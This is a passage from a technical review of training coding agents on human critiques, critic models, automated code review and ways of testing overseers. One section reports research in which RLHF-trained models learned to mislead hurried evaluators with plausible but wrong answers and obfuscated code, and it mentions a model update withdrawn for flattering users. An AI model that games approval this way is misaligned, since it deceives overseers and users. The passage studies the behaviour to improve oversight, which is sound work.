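Finally, an agent can learn to depend on rescue if training rewards runs that a person saved. Its success rate then rises under supervision but not when it works alone. The team should regularly test the agent without help and never count a rescued run as the agent's success. It also helps to track how often the agent gets into situations that used to prompt a takeover. If this happens more often after training, the reward for rescued runs has probably reinforced the mistakes that led to takeovers.

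## Writing critiques and training on them

A developer who misses the chance to take over from the agent can still read the finished patch and say what went wrong. But the comment can't be used directly as training data the way a takeover can, because imitating it would only teach the agent to write comments. The comment also refers to one particular patch, whereas next time the agent will have only the bug report. A training method therefore has to use the comment to improve the agent's first attempt, before anyone has commented.

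### What to put in a critique

In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to write one to four sentences explaining what was wrong with a program and how to fix it. Their instructions included two examples of bad comments. One described the fix but not the fault, and the other contained the corrected code.

For the date bug, a poor critique would be, "The dates are still wrong. Please be more careful." The agent can learn from this only that the patch failed, which a failing test would also have shown. The comment would apply whether the agent had edited the wrong file, made the wrong fix in the right file or missed a second bug elsewhere. An agent that tries to follow the comment may keep the wrong edit and add more checks around it.

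A good critique would be: "The search up to turn 9 was fine. At turn 10 you edited the display file, but the date is already a day late when it leaves the parser, which drops the time zone. Undo that edit, fix the parser and test a date just after midnight. If the parsed date had been right, the display file would have been the place to look." This locates the mistake and also lets the agent infer that it should check where a value first goes wrong before editing anything, a habit that should help in other projects. The critique's last sentence makes the agent less likely to conclude that every date bug is in the parser.

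### Refining the output and copying the result

Chen and colleagues collected their comments for a method called *imitation learning from language feedback* (ILF), which has five steps:

1. The model writes programs for a set of tasks.
2. A person picks a program that fails its tests and comments on it.
3. A second model reads the task, the program and the comment, and writes several refinements.
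4. The tests show which refinements work.
5. The original model learns by supervised fine-tuning to write a working refinement from the task alone.

In theory, the goal is a model that writes each output with a probability proportional to exp(β · reward). Nobody can sample from that model. A weak model may almost never produce a good output by chance, but the comment makes one much easier to find.

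Chen and colleagues tested ILF on short Python exercises with a model of 6.1 billion parameters. Annotators worked on the exercises where all 30 of the model's attempts had failed, which were a third of the total. The researchers trained the refining model on the annotators' comments and repairs for 44 of these exercises. It then used comments on another 128 to produce 78 working refinements, so each training example took about 1.6 comments. The table shows how often a single program from the fine-tuned model passed the tests on 100 other exercises.

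| Fine-tuning data | Programs that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| The dataset's own solutions | 22% |
| Refinements based on a model's comments | 25% |
| Repairs written by people | 33% |
| Refinements based on people's comments (ILF) | 36% |

The dataset's solutions are demonstrations for the same 78 exercises, and training on them did not help. Chen and colleagues suspect that these programs were too unlike the model's own code, since the original model gave a very low probability to more of them than of the refinements. A refinement corrects something the model wrote, so it has some of the advantages of on-policy data.

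With only 100 exercises, ILF's 3-point lead over human repairs could easily be due to chance. Its 14-point lead over the dataset's solutions is more convincing, but ILF also benefited from the 44 human repairs. When GPT-4 wrote the refinements without being trained on any repairs, the result was still 32%, although some of that may reflect GPT-4's own programming skill. The annotators took 27 minutes on average to write both a comment and a repair, so the study doesn't show how much time they would save by writing only the comment.

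The second experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. No automatic test can select refinements of these, so a language model estimated which of five refinements best followed the comment. After fine-tuning on 5,000 refinements, GPT-3's summaries beat human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% after fine-tuning on 5,000 human-written summaries. Both figures have an uncertainty of 1.7 points, so the advantage is small at best. Fine-tuning on the unrefined drafts gave 27.3%, so the comments and the selection together added only about 4 points.

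Adding preference comparisons helped much more. When a reward model trained on comparisons picked the best of 64 summaries from the ILF model, the chosen summaries beat the human-written ones 50.8% of the time. The comments and the comparisons apparently provided different information. However, generating 64 summaries for every request takes a lot of compute.

### The model as its own teacher

ILF trains the model on whole refinements, including the parts that were already right. SDPO, the method that Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) present in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, instead uses the feedback to score each token of the original attempt. It works like on-policy distillation, except that the teacher is the same model after reading the feedback. Training minimises

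loss = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ stop[ π(· | x, f, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ] ),

where x is the request, y is the model's own attempt, f is the feedback and the sum runs over the tokens of the attempt. KL is the same divergence as in on-policy distillation, here between the model's probabilities without the feedback and its probabilities with it. "Stop" means that training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise, the model could also reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

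In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, the task is to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the model originally gave the plus sign after "n" a probability of 0.9 and a closing bracket 0.08. After reading the feedback, it gives the plus sign 0.05 and the bracket 0.9. The plus sign then gets a score of ln(0.05/0.9) = −2.9, and the bracket gets ln(0.9/0.08) = +2.4. Tokens whose probabilities the feedback barely changes get scores near zero. The model learns to prefer the bracket even though it never wrote one there, and it does so without generating a new answer.

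The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 131 programming-contest problems. The teacher saw error messages and failed tests, plus a correct solution if another of the model's attempts had solved the problem. SDPO raised accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, which uses only the test results as a reward. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers, which is close to ILF, gave 42.7%.

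The model apparently trained on the same 131 problems with half of the tests held back, so these scores don't show how well it would do on new problems. Hübotter and colleagues did use separate test questions for science and tool use, where the only feedback was the model's own successful attempts. SDPO averaged 70.2% on those questions and GRPO averaged 66.6%.

SDPO depends on the model's ability to use feedback, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The teacher also has to change slowly. When it changed as fast as the student, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. With a teacher that never changed, accuracy reached 48.8%.

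### Learning from a second attempt

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model makes an attempt, reads a critique and tries again. Rewarding both attempts in the usual way mostly improves the second one. That is little use if the model will have to answer without a critique, so Song and colleagues trained it to give the second answer in response to the original request. Each second answer gets the weight

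weight = its reward − average reward of the first attempts.

Suppose two of eight first attempts are right, and all eight second attempts are. Subtracting the average of the first attempts gives each second attempt a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. GRPO would normally subtract the average of the second attempts, which is 1, so every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

Song and colleagues also trained the model to predict the critique of its own answer, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. To predict a critique, the model has to recognise the mistake. This training improved the model's first answers too.

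Critique-GRPO (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*) generates refinements only when all of the first attempts at a problem fail. It adds a few refinements to GRPO's group of attempts, choosing correct ones where possible, and gives extra weight to refinement tokens that the model would rarely have written.

The table compares each method with reinforcement learning on rewards alone. Song and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Knights and Knaves is a set of logic puzzles about who is lying.

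| Method | Source of feedback | Task | Rewards alone | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | Program output and the model's own solutions | Programming contests | 41.2% | 48.8% |
| Copying second attempts | A much larger model | Knights and Knaves | 37.3% | 80.2% |
| Copying second attempts | A much larger model | Competition mathematics | 52.6% | 54.8% |
| Predicting critiques | A much larger model | Knights and Knaves | 37.3% | 88.0% |
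| Predicting critiques | A much larger model | Competition mathematics | 52.6% | 56.7% |
| Critique-GRPO (Qwen2.5-7B) | GPT-4o | Average of eight reasoning tests | 42.7% | 47.1% |
| Critique-GRPO (Qwen3-8B) | GPT-4o | Average of eight reasoning tests | 64.5% | 68.3% |

The gains were largest on puzzles, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, and were only 2 to 4 points on competition mathematics. No person wrote any of this feedback, so the evidence for training on human comments still comes mostly from ILF, which used much older models.

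### How much the words contribute

These methods also change how training works, so the gains in the table don't all come from the content of the critiques. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the critiques with a single sentence saying that the solution was incorrect. Critique-GRPO still kept a little over two fifths of its gain on both models. When they added its components one at a time, language feedback contributed 0.6 points, choosing better refinements 0.7, and the extra weight on unlikely tokens 3.1. This breakdown somewhat understates the importance of the critiques, because the extra weight applies only to refinements, and better critiques produce better refinements.

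The words of a critique made a much bigger difference to whether the model could fix its answer. Zhang and colleagues asked a model to retry the 29% of training problems it still failed after reinforcement learning. It solved 7% of them when told only that its answer was wrong, and adding the correct final answer didn't help. It solved 55% when given a step-by-step critique.

For SDPO, the model's own solutions were at least as useful as the program output. In a shorter training run, the output alone gave 39.9%, a solution alone gave 42.6%, and both together gave 48.3%. An error message shows how a program failed, but the model has to work out the cause. A developer who has found the cause can tell the model what it is, though none of these experiments tested that.

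### The whole output, a passage or each step

A comment can apply to the whole output, to one passage or to every step. Researchers call feedback on every step *process supervision* and usually give it as a score per step. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, cite earlier work in which training on such scores produced better mathematical reasoning than training on scores for the final answer. Their own experiment tested written feedback on each step instead.

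Researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 282 mathematics problems with a method similar to SDPO. In one condition, the teacher read a reference solution. In another, it read a critique that followed the student's own steps, written by a larger model that had seen the reference solution. The student answered 35.8% of test questions correctly after training with the critiques, 30.6% with the reference solutions and 19.7% with rewards alone.

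The critiques' lead over reference solutions amounts to fewer than two of the test's 30 problems. Kara and Ersoy also reported each method's best result from several points in training, which makes small differences less reliable. The scores for individual tokens are more informative. Given a reference solution, the teacher lowered the probability of nearly every token, even in fully correct answers, because the solution's wording and notation differed from the student's. With the step-by-step critique, the correct steps before the mistake got positive scores, and the large negative scores came just after it.

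This worked only if the critique repeated the correct steps word for word. When the critic wrote "This step is correct" instead, the teacher again lowered the probability of correct steps, because the critique no longer contained their wording. A developer who identifies turn 10 as the first mistake doesn't have to retype the nine good turns, though, because software can copy them into the critique.

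Step-by-step language feedback can also train robots. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) labelled every action in simulated control tasks with a description of the robot's progress, whether the action was good and how to move instead. A language model learned to produce these labels from the actions. The policy then learned to choose actions that would get the same labels as the expert's, and it outperformed methods that reduce feedback to scores. But the original labels came from a rule-based program, which can label thousands of steps with almost no human effort.

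People can comment on passages with less effort, at least in short answers. Finding the faulty step in a long agent run is much harder. None of these experiments had the same critic comment at all three levels, so the best level for a given amount of human time is unknown. For a long run, identifying the first mistake seems a sensible compromise, since it accounts for most of the saving in Xu and colleagues' theory.

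### Wrong critiques and ignored critiques

Model-written comments were a weak point in the ILF study. Chen and colleagues examined 50 comments by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, on programs that had all failed their tests. 14% of the comments identified nothing to fix (such as "Great job!"), and another 8% were irrelevant. Human comments covered 1.8 bugs on average, compared with 1.1 for InstructGPT's. Current models write far better comments but may still miss faults.

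How much a wrong critique matters depends on the training method. If the developer wrongly blames the display code, ILF will probably discard the resulting patch because it fails the tests. SDPO has no such check, so a wrong comment changes the teacher's probabilities and the student learns from them directly. SDPO is therefore riskier when nobody has verified the comments or when the work has no tests.

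A long critique can also be hard to follow. In ILF, the refining model produced a working program less often when a comment covered more bugs. Programs with many bugs are harder to fix anyway, but Chen and colleagues suggest splitting long comments and dealing with one point at a time.

Sometimes the refining model doesn't use the comment. A passing test doesn't rule this out, because the model may have fixed the program by itself. InstructGPT's refinements were often right even when its comments were wrong. Chen and colleagues tested whether their original model used the comments by giving it ones written for other programs. With the matching comment, at least one of ten refinements worked for 13.8% of tasks, but with an unrelated comment this fell to 4.0%. Most of the successes therefore depended on the comment's content. A team can run the same check on its own refining model before paying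 for thousands of critiques.

Detecting an ignored comment is harder without tests. In the summarization study, a model judged whether each refinement followed the comment, but evaluators preferred its choice to a random one only 56% of the time, slightly better than chance. Picking the longest refinement did better, at 65%.

Showing the model its own faulty answer can have a similar effect. When Hübotter and colleagues included the original attempt in the teacher's prompt, the share of the teacher's new answers that produced the same program output as the original rose from 10% to 30%. The student's accuracy after training fell from 48.3% to 44.5%. This complicates the use of human critiques, which often make sense only next to the work they describe.

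### Comments applied too widely

A model trained on a comment can also apply it in situations where it wasn't meant to apply. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who doesn't want emojis in emails to their boss. A model trained on this comment may stop using emojis in everything it writes. They found that existing methods that were better at getting the model to follow a comment where it applied also changed its behaviour more elsewhere.

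Their remedy, C3PO, turns a single comment into three sets of training prompts. For the instruction to answer Python coding questions with code alone, the sets would look like this:

- The comment applies: "Write a basic Queue class in Python."
- The comment nearly applies: "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?"
- The comment has nothing to do with the prompt: "When did the Haitian revolution begin?"

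GPT-4 writes the first two sets, and the third comes from an existing dataset. Where the comment applies, the model answers once normally and once with the comment in mind, and training treats the second answer as the preferred one. For the other prompts, the model learns to keep its original answers. The full loss is

loss = preference loss (applies) + λ₁ · copying loss (unrelated) + λ₂ · copying loss (nearly applies),

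where λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training protects the old behaviour. C3PO followed comments about as well as a model with the comment in its prompt, and applied them too widely 30% less.

The near misses matter most for the date bug, because an agent that learns only from "fix the parser" may edit the parser whenever a date looks wrong. A useful near miss would be a project where the parser works and the bug is in the display code. But C3PO relies on GPT-4 to predict where a comment applies, and those predictions may be wrong for an unfamiliar codebase. This is another reason for the developer to state the comment's limits, as the last sentence of the good critique does.

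### Self-critique without outside information

If a model could reliably criticise its own work, nobody would need to write critiques. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether Qwen2.5-Coder could do this on programming-contest problems. The model wrote a solution, received feedback and revised it once. These figures measure the revised solutions, not the effect of training on them.

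| Feedback before the revision | Solved | Wrong solutions fixed | Right solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 7.88% | – | – |
| The model's own critique | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Raw test results | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
| The model's own critique, based on test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |

All percentages are shares of the whole problem set. By itself, the model broke almost as many solutions as it fixed, because it often couldn't tell which were wrong. Test results prevented this when the model used them to write a critique before revising. Raw test results helped much less, because a failed test doesn't show why a solution is wrong.

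Self-critique looks better as part of training. With Critique-GRPO, a version of Qwen3-8B that criticised its own answers averaged 68.1% on the eight reasoning tests, compared with 63.8% for ordinary GRPO. A likely reason is that training can reward the revisions that turn out right and penalise the rest, so even an unreliable critic is useful if it sometimes leads to a solution. When a model revises an answer once outside training, there is no similar step to filter out bad revisions.

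Xie and colleagues also trained a separate critic by rewarding it when the revised program passed the tests. It reached 11.76% without seeing any test results, and 15.15% after three rounds of critique and revision. The tests were needed only to train the critic. In the date example, the developer could have the agent run the parser on one date and use the result to criticise its patch. This should work better than asking it to look at the patch again.

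## Judging work the overseer could not have produced

A developer who can't write a date parser can still run one and see that the result is a day late. That developer can't supply a good demonstration, correction or takeover, but can write a critique. If AI systems take on work that few people can do, critiques may be all that most overseers can offer, provided that judging the work is easier than producing it.

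### Why judging should be easier

The usual argument compares finding a solution with checking one. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes a logic puzzle in which a model must set nine variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. Finding a solution could mean trying up to 512 combinations, while checking a proposed one only requires reading each clause once. Someone who has been told which clause fails can confirm it by looking up three values.

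That last step is why researchers build critic models to help human judges. The critic searches for the fault, and the person only has to confirm it.

The argument works better for rejecting work than for approving it. One failed clause proves an answer wrong, but proving it right requires checking every clause, and a patch doesn't come with a complete list of things to check. One wrong date is enough to reject the developer's parser, but the parser could get a hundred dates right and still mishandle leap years.

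In the timings given earlier, experts took well under half as long to judge work as to produce it, but those timings don't show whether the judgements were right. Judgements are often wrong when the work has hidden faults. In a study by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, developers reviewed programs of 75 to 528 lines with deliberately inserted problems, such as a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8. Reviewers working without help found a median of 50% of the problems, although nearly all the participants were working professionals and the programs needed no specialist knowledge.

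### The first critic models

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on critiques that people had written of summaries. They then tested whether the model's critiques helped people find flaws in summaries written by the model, by people working honestly, and by people who had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot. Some people examined each kind with up to eight suggestions from the model, and others did so without any. Nobody had a time limit.

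People found about 50% more flaws with help. In the misleading summaries, they found the deliberate flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it, which is still less than half. The writers of those summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so people weren't simply accepting bad suggestions. The model could often identify a poor summary without being able to point to the flaw, and larger models didn't clearly close this gap. A critic's failure to find a specific flaw is therefore weak evidence that the work is sound.

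Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. They trained it mostly on bugs that people had inserted:

1. A contractor edits an answer from ChatGPT to add a subtle bug and describes the bug as a code reviewer would.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. (The researchers didn't enforce this strictly.)
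3. The contractor ranks three model-written critiques and their own description of the bug.
4. A reward model learns to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to score well on it.

Inserting a bug gives the contractor something definite to look for in each critique. When no bug was inserted, contractors agreed less about which critique was better. Critics trained only on unmodified code also did much worse.

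Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors and in more than 80% of cases with inserted bugs. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues attribute the human critics' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews and unfamiliar libraries, and accept that better reviewers surely exist. A person had already caught each of the natural errors, so the 63% figure doesn't measure how the critiques compare on errors that nobody had noticed.

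### Finding faults and inventing them

A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs, but it also invents more. CriticGPT controls this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + m × number of passages criticised,

where m is a setting. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 3.0 and one with five comments scores 2.2. At m = 0.1 the short one wins by 3.2 to 2.7, and at m = 0.5 the long one wins by 4.7 to 4.0. Nobody knows which setting produces the best training data. To find out, a team would have to train a separate model on the feedback collected at each setting, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive.

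When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique, their critiques were more complete than those they wrote unaided and about as complete as CriticGPT's alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than the contractors' unaided critiques. The contractors mostly kept or deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they mainly filtered out bad claims and would usually not catch a fault that CriticGPT had missed.

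The researchers also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". A second contractor agreed that there was a serious problem in 24% of the cases where the critic reported one. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors lowered the rating as severely for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that the critic had picked out. Contractors could also have accepted problems that didn't exist, since nobody knew the true quality of these answers.

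### Automated code review in 2025 and 2026

Current critics are much stronger. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 1,000 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) from open-source projects, each containing a bug that a person later confirmed. The agents could explore the project but weren't told there was a bug. The best one, using Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, at about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so in 47.7%.

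Half of these bugs had got past the original human reviewers, and the best agent caught 64.2% of that half. This is good evidence that a critic can add to what people find. The paper also estimates that people and the agent together would catch 82.1% of all the bugs, but no such team was tested. The estimate is the average of 64.2% and 100%, the second figure being for the other half, which consists of bugs that people had caught. It assumes that people would review just as carefully with an agent's comments in front of them.

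The agents had the kinds of difficulty one would expect of a human judge. Their odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the changed lines, after adjusting for other differences. They did worse on large changes and on changes meant to fix another bug, perhaps because they concentrated on whether the fix looked plausible. Some believed misleading descriptions or code comments. Performance also dropped by up to 25.5% on two large private codebases, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the project. The patch for the date bug belongs to two of the harder groups, because it is a bug fix and its fault lies outside the changed file.

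The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. The best agent made about six comments per review, and nobody checked whether the comments that didn't match the known bug were right. Other figures can be ambiguous. One practitioner quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) claims that CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer, catches about 82% of planted bugs with a 15% false positive rate. If 15% of its comments are wrong, a developer can mostly trust them. But the figure could also mean that the tool flags 15% of sound patches. If one patch in ten is faulty, 100 patches would then produce about 8 correct alarms and 13.5 false ones, so most alarms would be wrong.

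*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's code reviewer as a check on code that nobody should assume is correct. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that OpenAI chose to let the reviewer miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, and that OpenAI's developers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. The share of comments that were right could be higher or lower, because developers can ignore a good comment or act on a bad one.

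### What help does to the human judge

Tufano and colleagues tested this with 29 developers and 72 reviews. Some developers worked alone, some began with a review by ChatGPT (then GPT-4), and some began with a review that listed every inserted problem. The researchers had prepared that last review themselves but told participants it was automatic.

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review kept 89% of the issues it raised. They found a median of 50% of the inserted problems, no more than those working alone. ChatGPT had already listed 42% on average, so they added few of their own. They also concentrated on the lines ChatGPT had mentioned. Across all reviews, developers commented on 371 different lines when they started from ChatGPT's review and 484 when they worked alone. ChatGPT's help didn't save time either, as reviews took 56 minutes on average with it and 42 without, though the difference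 could be due to chance.

The difference from Saunders and colleagues' results may be due to how much people kept searching for themselves. People in that study also took most of their criticisms from the model, but they were told to list every flaw they could find. The developers seem to have searched less outside the lines that ChatGPT mentioned. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automatic review only after the person has finished their own, which preserves the second opinion but gives up any time saving.

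A stronger critic makes this both less harmful and harder to notice. Developers who received the complete list usually reported everything on it, so they did very well only because the list was complete. If a critic catches 72% of bugs, the other 28% will be found only if the person still looks beyond the critic's list. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists the effect of AI-written code on reviewers' automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output unchecked) as a question for future experiments.

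Often, people may not judge the work at all. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, and that agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. Maintainers may have read some of the code without commenting.

### Using judgement to repair the demonstrations

An overseer who demonstrates badly may still be able to tell which of two answers is better. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, studied what to do with such comparisons when they are unreliable too. The usual approach fine-tunes a model on the demonstrations and then applies direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable and penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. Their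 alternative uses the comparisons to improve the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it didn't train on, so that it can't repeat memorised mistakes.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstration if the supervisor prefers the new answer, up to 15% of the set per round, starting with the most confident choices.
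5. Train a new model from scratch on the updated set, and repeat.

Most of the experiments used a small model as the unreliable supervisor. Models with 2 or 7 billion parameters supplied demonstrations and comparisons for models with 7 or 70 billion, on school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. Label refinement beat DPO in all four settings, but the differences were modest. On mathematics, both methods scored between about 35% and 39% with the smaller pair of models, and between about 66% and 72% with the larger pair. DPO brought little or no improvement over fine-tuning alone.

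In a second experiment, people had only one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute for each comparison. One person, asked to explain a random forest, described an unmapped woodland, and another person replaced that answer with a model's explanation of the machine-learning method. Over two rounds, the 70-billion-parameter model again improved more with refinement than with DPO.

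DPO struggled when the comparisons were unreliable. It needed a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, to keep the model from learning the supervisor's mistakes, but that penalty also stopped the model from unlearning what the poor demonstrations had taught it. Label refinement avoids this problem by retraining from scratch each time. DPO worked well when the comparisons were reliable.

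Ye and colleagues argue that the demonstrations improve as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time and the new answers are at least as good as the old ones. Suppose only the new answer is right for 300 prompts, and only the old one for 200. A supervisor who is right 60% of the time makes 180 good replacements and 80 bad ones, a gain of 100. If the numbers are 100 and 400 instead, the same supervisor makes 60 good replacements and 160 bad ones, a loss of 100. The method worked because the fine-tuned models outperformed the demonstrations they were trained on. The supervisor's comparisons also mattered, since replacing demonstrations without them made the models worse.

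For a developer who doesn't know the parser well, this favours keeping their imperfect fixes as a starting point and using their judgement to replace the worst ones. The study didn't test critiques, so it doesn't show that comparisons are better. It also didn't test reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. A person in a hurry may make different mistakes from one who lacks the skill.

### When approval rewards convincing mistakes

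Using human judgement as a reward carries a further risk, because a model can earn approval by looking right even when it is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models on rewards that imitated human judgement. They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about a long text, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Training barely changed how often the models were right.

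| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests. After training, wrong programs could pass every test that an evaluator wrote. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators put in similar effort, spending 558 seconds on each program from the trained model and 540 on each from the untrained one. On the questions, training made the model better at inventing evidence and defending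 a wrong answer consistently.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code. The training program had cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward models never received the texts, so the model could learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full texts and used a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because hurried people can't check a long text either.

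The critique largely undermines the claim that ordinary training produced the effect on question answering. It weakens the programming result less, though the training program also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of answers, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the programming experiment or the human evaluations. They accept the general danger, which has appeared in deployed systems trained on users' reactions. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users excessively.

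Rewarding a model for approval is dangerous when the judge can't check the answer and being right adds little to the reward. Both conditions are more likely when the overseer couldn't have done the work. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

A critique may be safer than approval because it makes a specific, checkable claim, but Wen and colleagues leave this question to future work. Like other models trained on human ratings, a critic can be rewarded for misleading the rater, in this case by inventing a convincing bug. Inserting bugs into the work reduces this risk because the rater then knows of at least one real fault.

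### Testing the overseer

Planted faults can measure how well an overseer judges finished work, as well as reveal lapses in attention. Someone other than the overseer should plant them, and the sample should include sound work, because a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every fault. Small samples leave a lot of doubt. If an overseer catches 14 of 20 faults, or 70%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Catching 70 of 100 narrows that range to between 60% and 78%.

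The planted faults must also resemble real ones. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run, including one in the leap-year rule. For bugs that required knowledge of a particular field, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong interpolation method, and in all five reviews Claude called the method correct and criticized something else. The experiments used only five functions each, but they show how a test with easy faults could give the developer false confidence. Faults from the team's own history are better. Yang and colleagues built their benchmark this way, by tracing each bug fix back to the change that introduced the bug.

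Reviewing work more than once helps to estimate how many faults remain. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults and a second, working separately, finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The second reviewer found half of the faults that the first found. If the second also found half of all the faults, then those 10 imply a total of about 20. Together the reviewers have found 16, which leaves about four. This estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same faults, as two people with the same training or two copies of one model probably will. Such reviewers may also agree that work is sound only because neither could see what was wrong with it.

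Where the truth is available, overseers should check their verdicts against it and count wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately. For the date bug, a colleague could run each patch on a thousand dates and compare the results with those of a well-tested library. Suppose 60 of 100 patches work, and the developer approves 54 of those and 16 of the faulty ones. The developer is right about 78% of the patches but approves 40% of the faulty ones, and a model trained on those approvals would learn to produce more faulty patches of the same kind. The colleague should repeat the comparison after each round of training, using dates that neither the agent nor the developer has seen. If approval rises while the share of working patches stays the same, the agent is getting better at convincing the developer, and further training on that approval will make the problem worse.

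## Testing channels against each other and combining them

Checking the agent's patches on a thousand dates shows whether it is improving, but not whether the developer would have achieved more by spending the same time on another channel. Theory gives only rough guidance, because it depends on quantities like the recovery cost, which nobody knows for a real codebase. The developer can instead try several channels for a few hours each before committing the rest of their time.

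### Designing a pilot

A fair pilot uses the same kinds of task, the same starting model, the same people and the same total time for every channel. That total should include time spent reading, watching, switching and giving feedback that is later discarded. Each training method also needs roughly equal tuning, since a method that an engineer has adjusted for a month will probably beat one set up yesterday.

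If each person uses only one channel, a channel may look best only because the better programmers happened to use it. If everybody uses every channel, they improve with practice, and someone who has already fixed a bug will find it much easier to critique an agent's attempt to fix it. So different people should use the channels in different orders, and nobody should see the same bug twice.

The test needs bugs that nobody used for feedback. Suppose the developer sets aside 100. In 60, the agent starts from the bug report. In the other 40, it starts just after a mistake that the untrained agent made, with the wrong edit and misleading transcript left in place. The developer should choose these 40 before any training, so that they don't favour the agent trained on any one channel. The first 60 are a better guide to overall performance, but the 40 are needed to test recovery, because an agent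 that makes fewer mistakes may do well on the 60 without being good at recovering from them.

The developer also has to decide in advance when to stop. One option is to retrain and test halfway through the pilot and again at the end, and drop any channel that is clearly behind. Small differences mean little at this scale. Suppose the agents trained on corrections and critiques get different results on 30 of the 100 bugs, and the corrections agent succeeds on 20 of those. That is a 10-point lead, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time. Repeated checks make a lucky lead more likely, so it is sensible to require stronger evidence. For a split that chance would produce less than 1% of the time, the corrections agent would have to succeed on at least 23 of the 30. If no channel is clearly ahead when the time runs out, the developer should pick the one that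 is easiest to organise.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, give a more exact rule for a robot that asks people questions. The robot looks for the question with the highest

expected information − cost,

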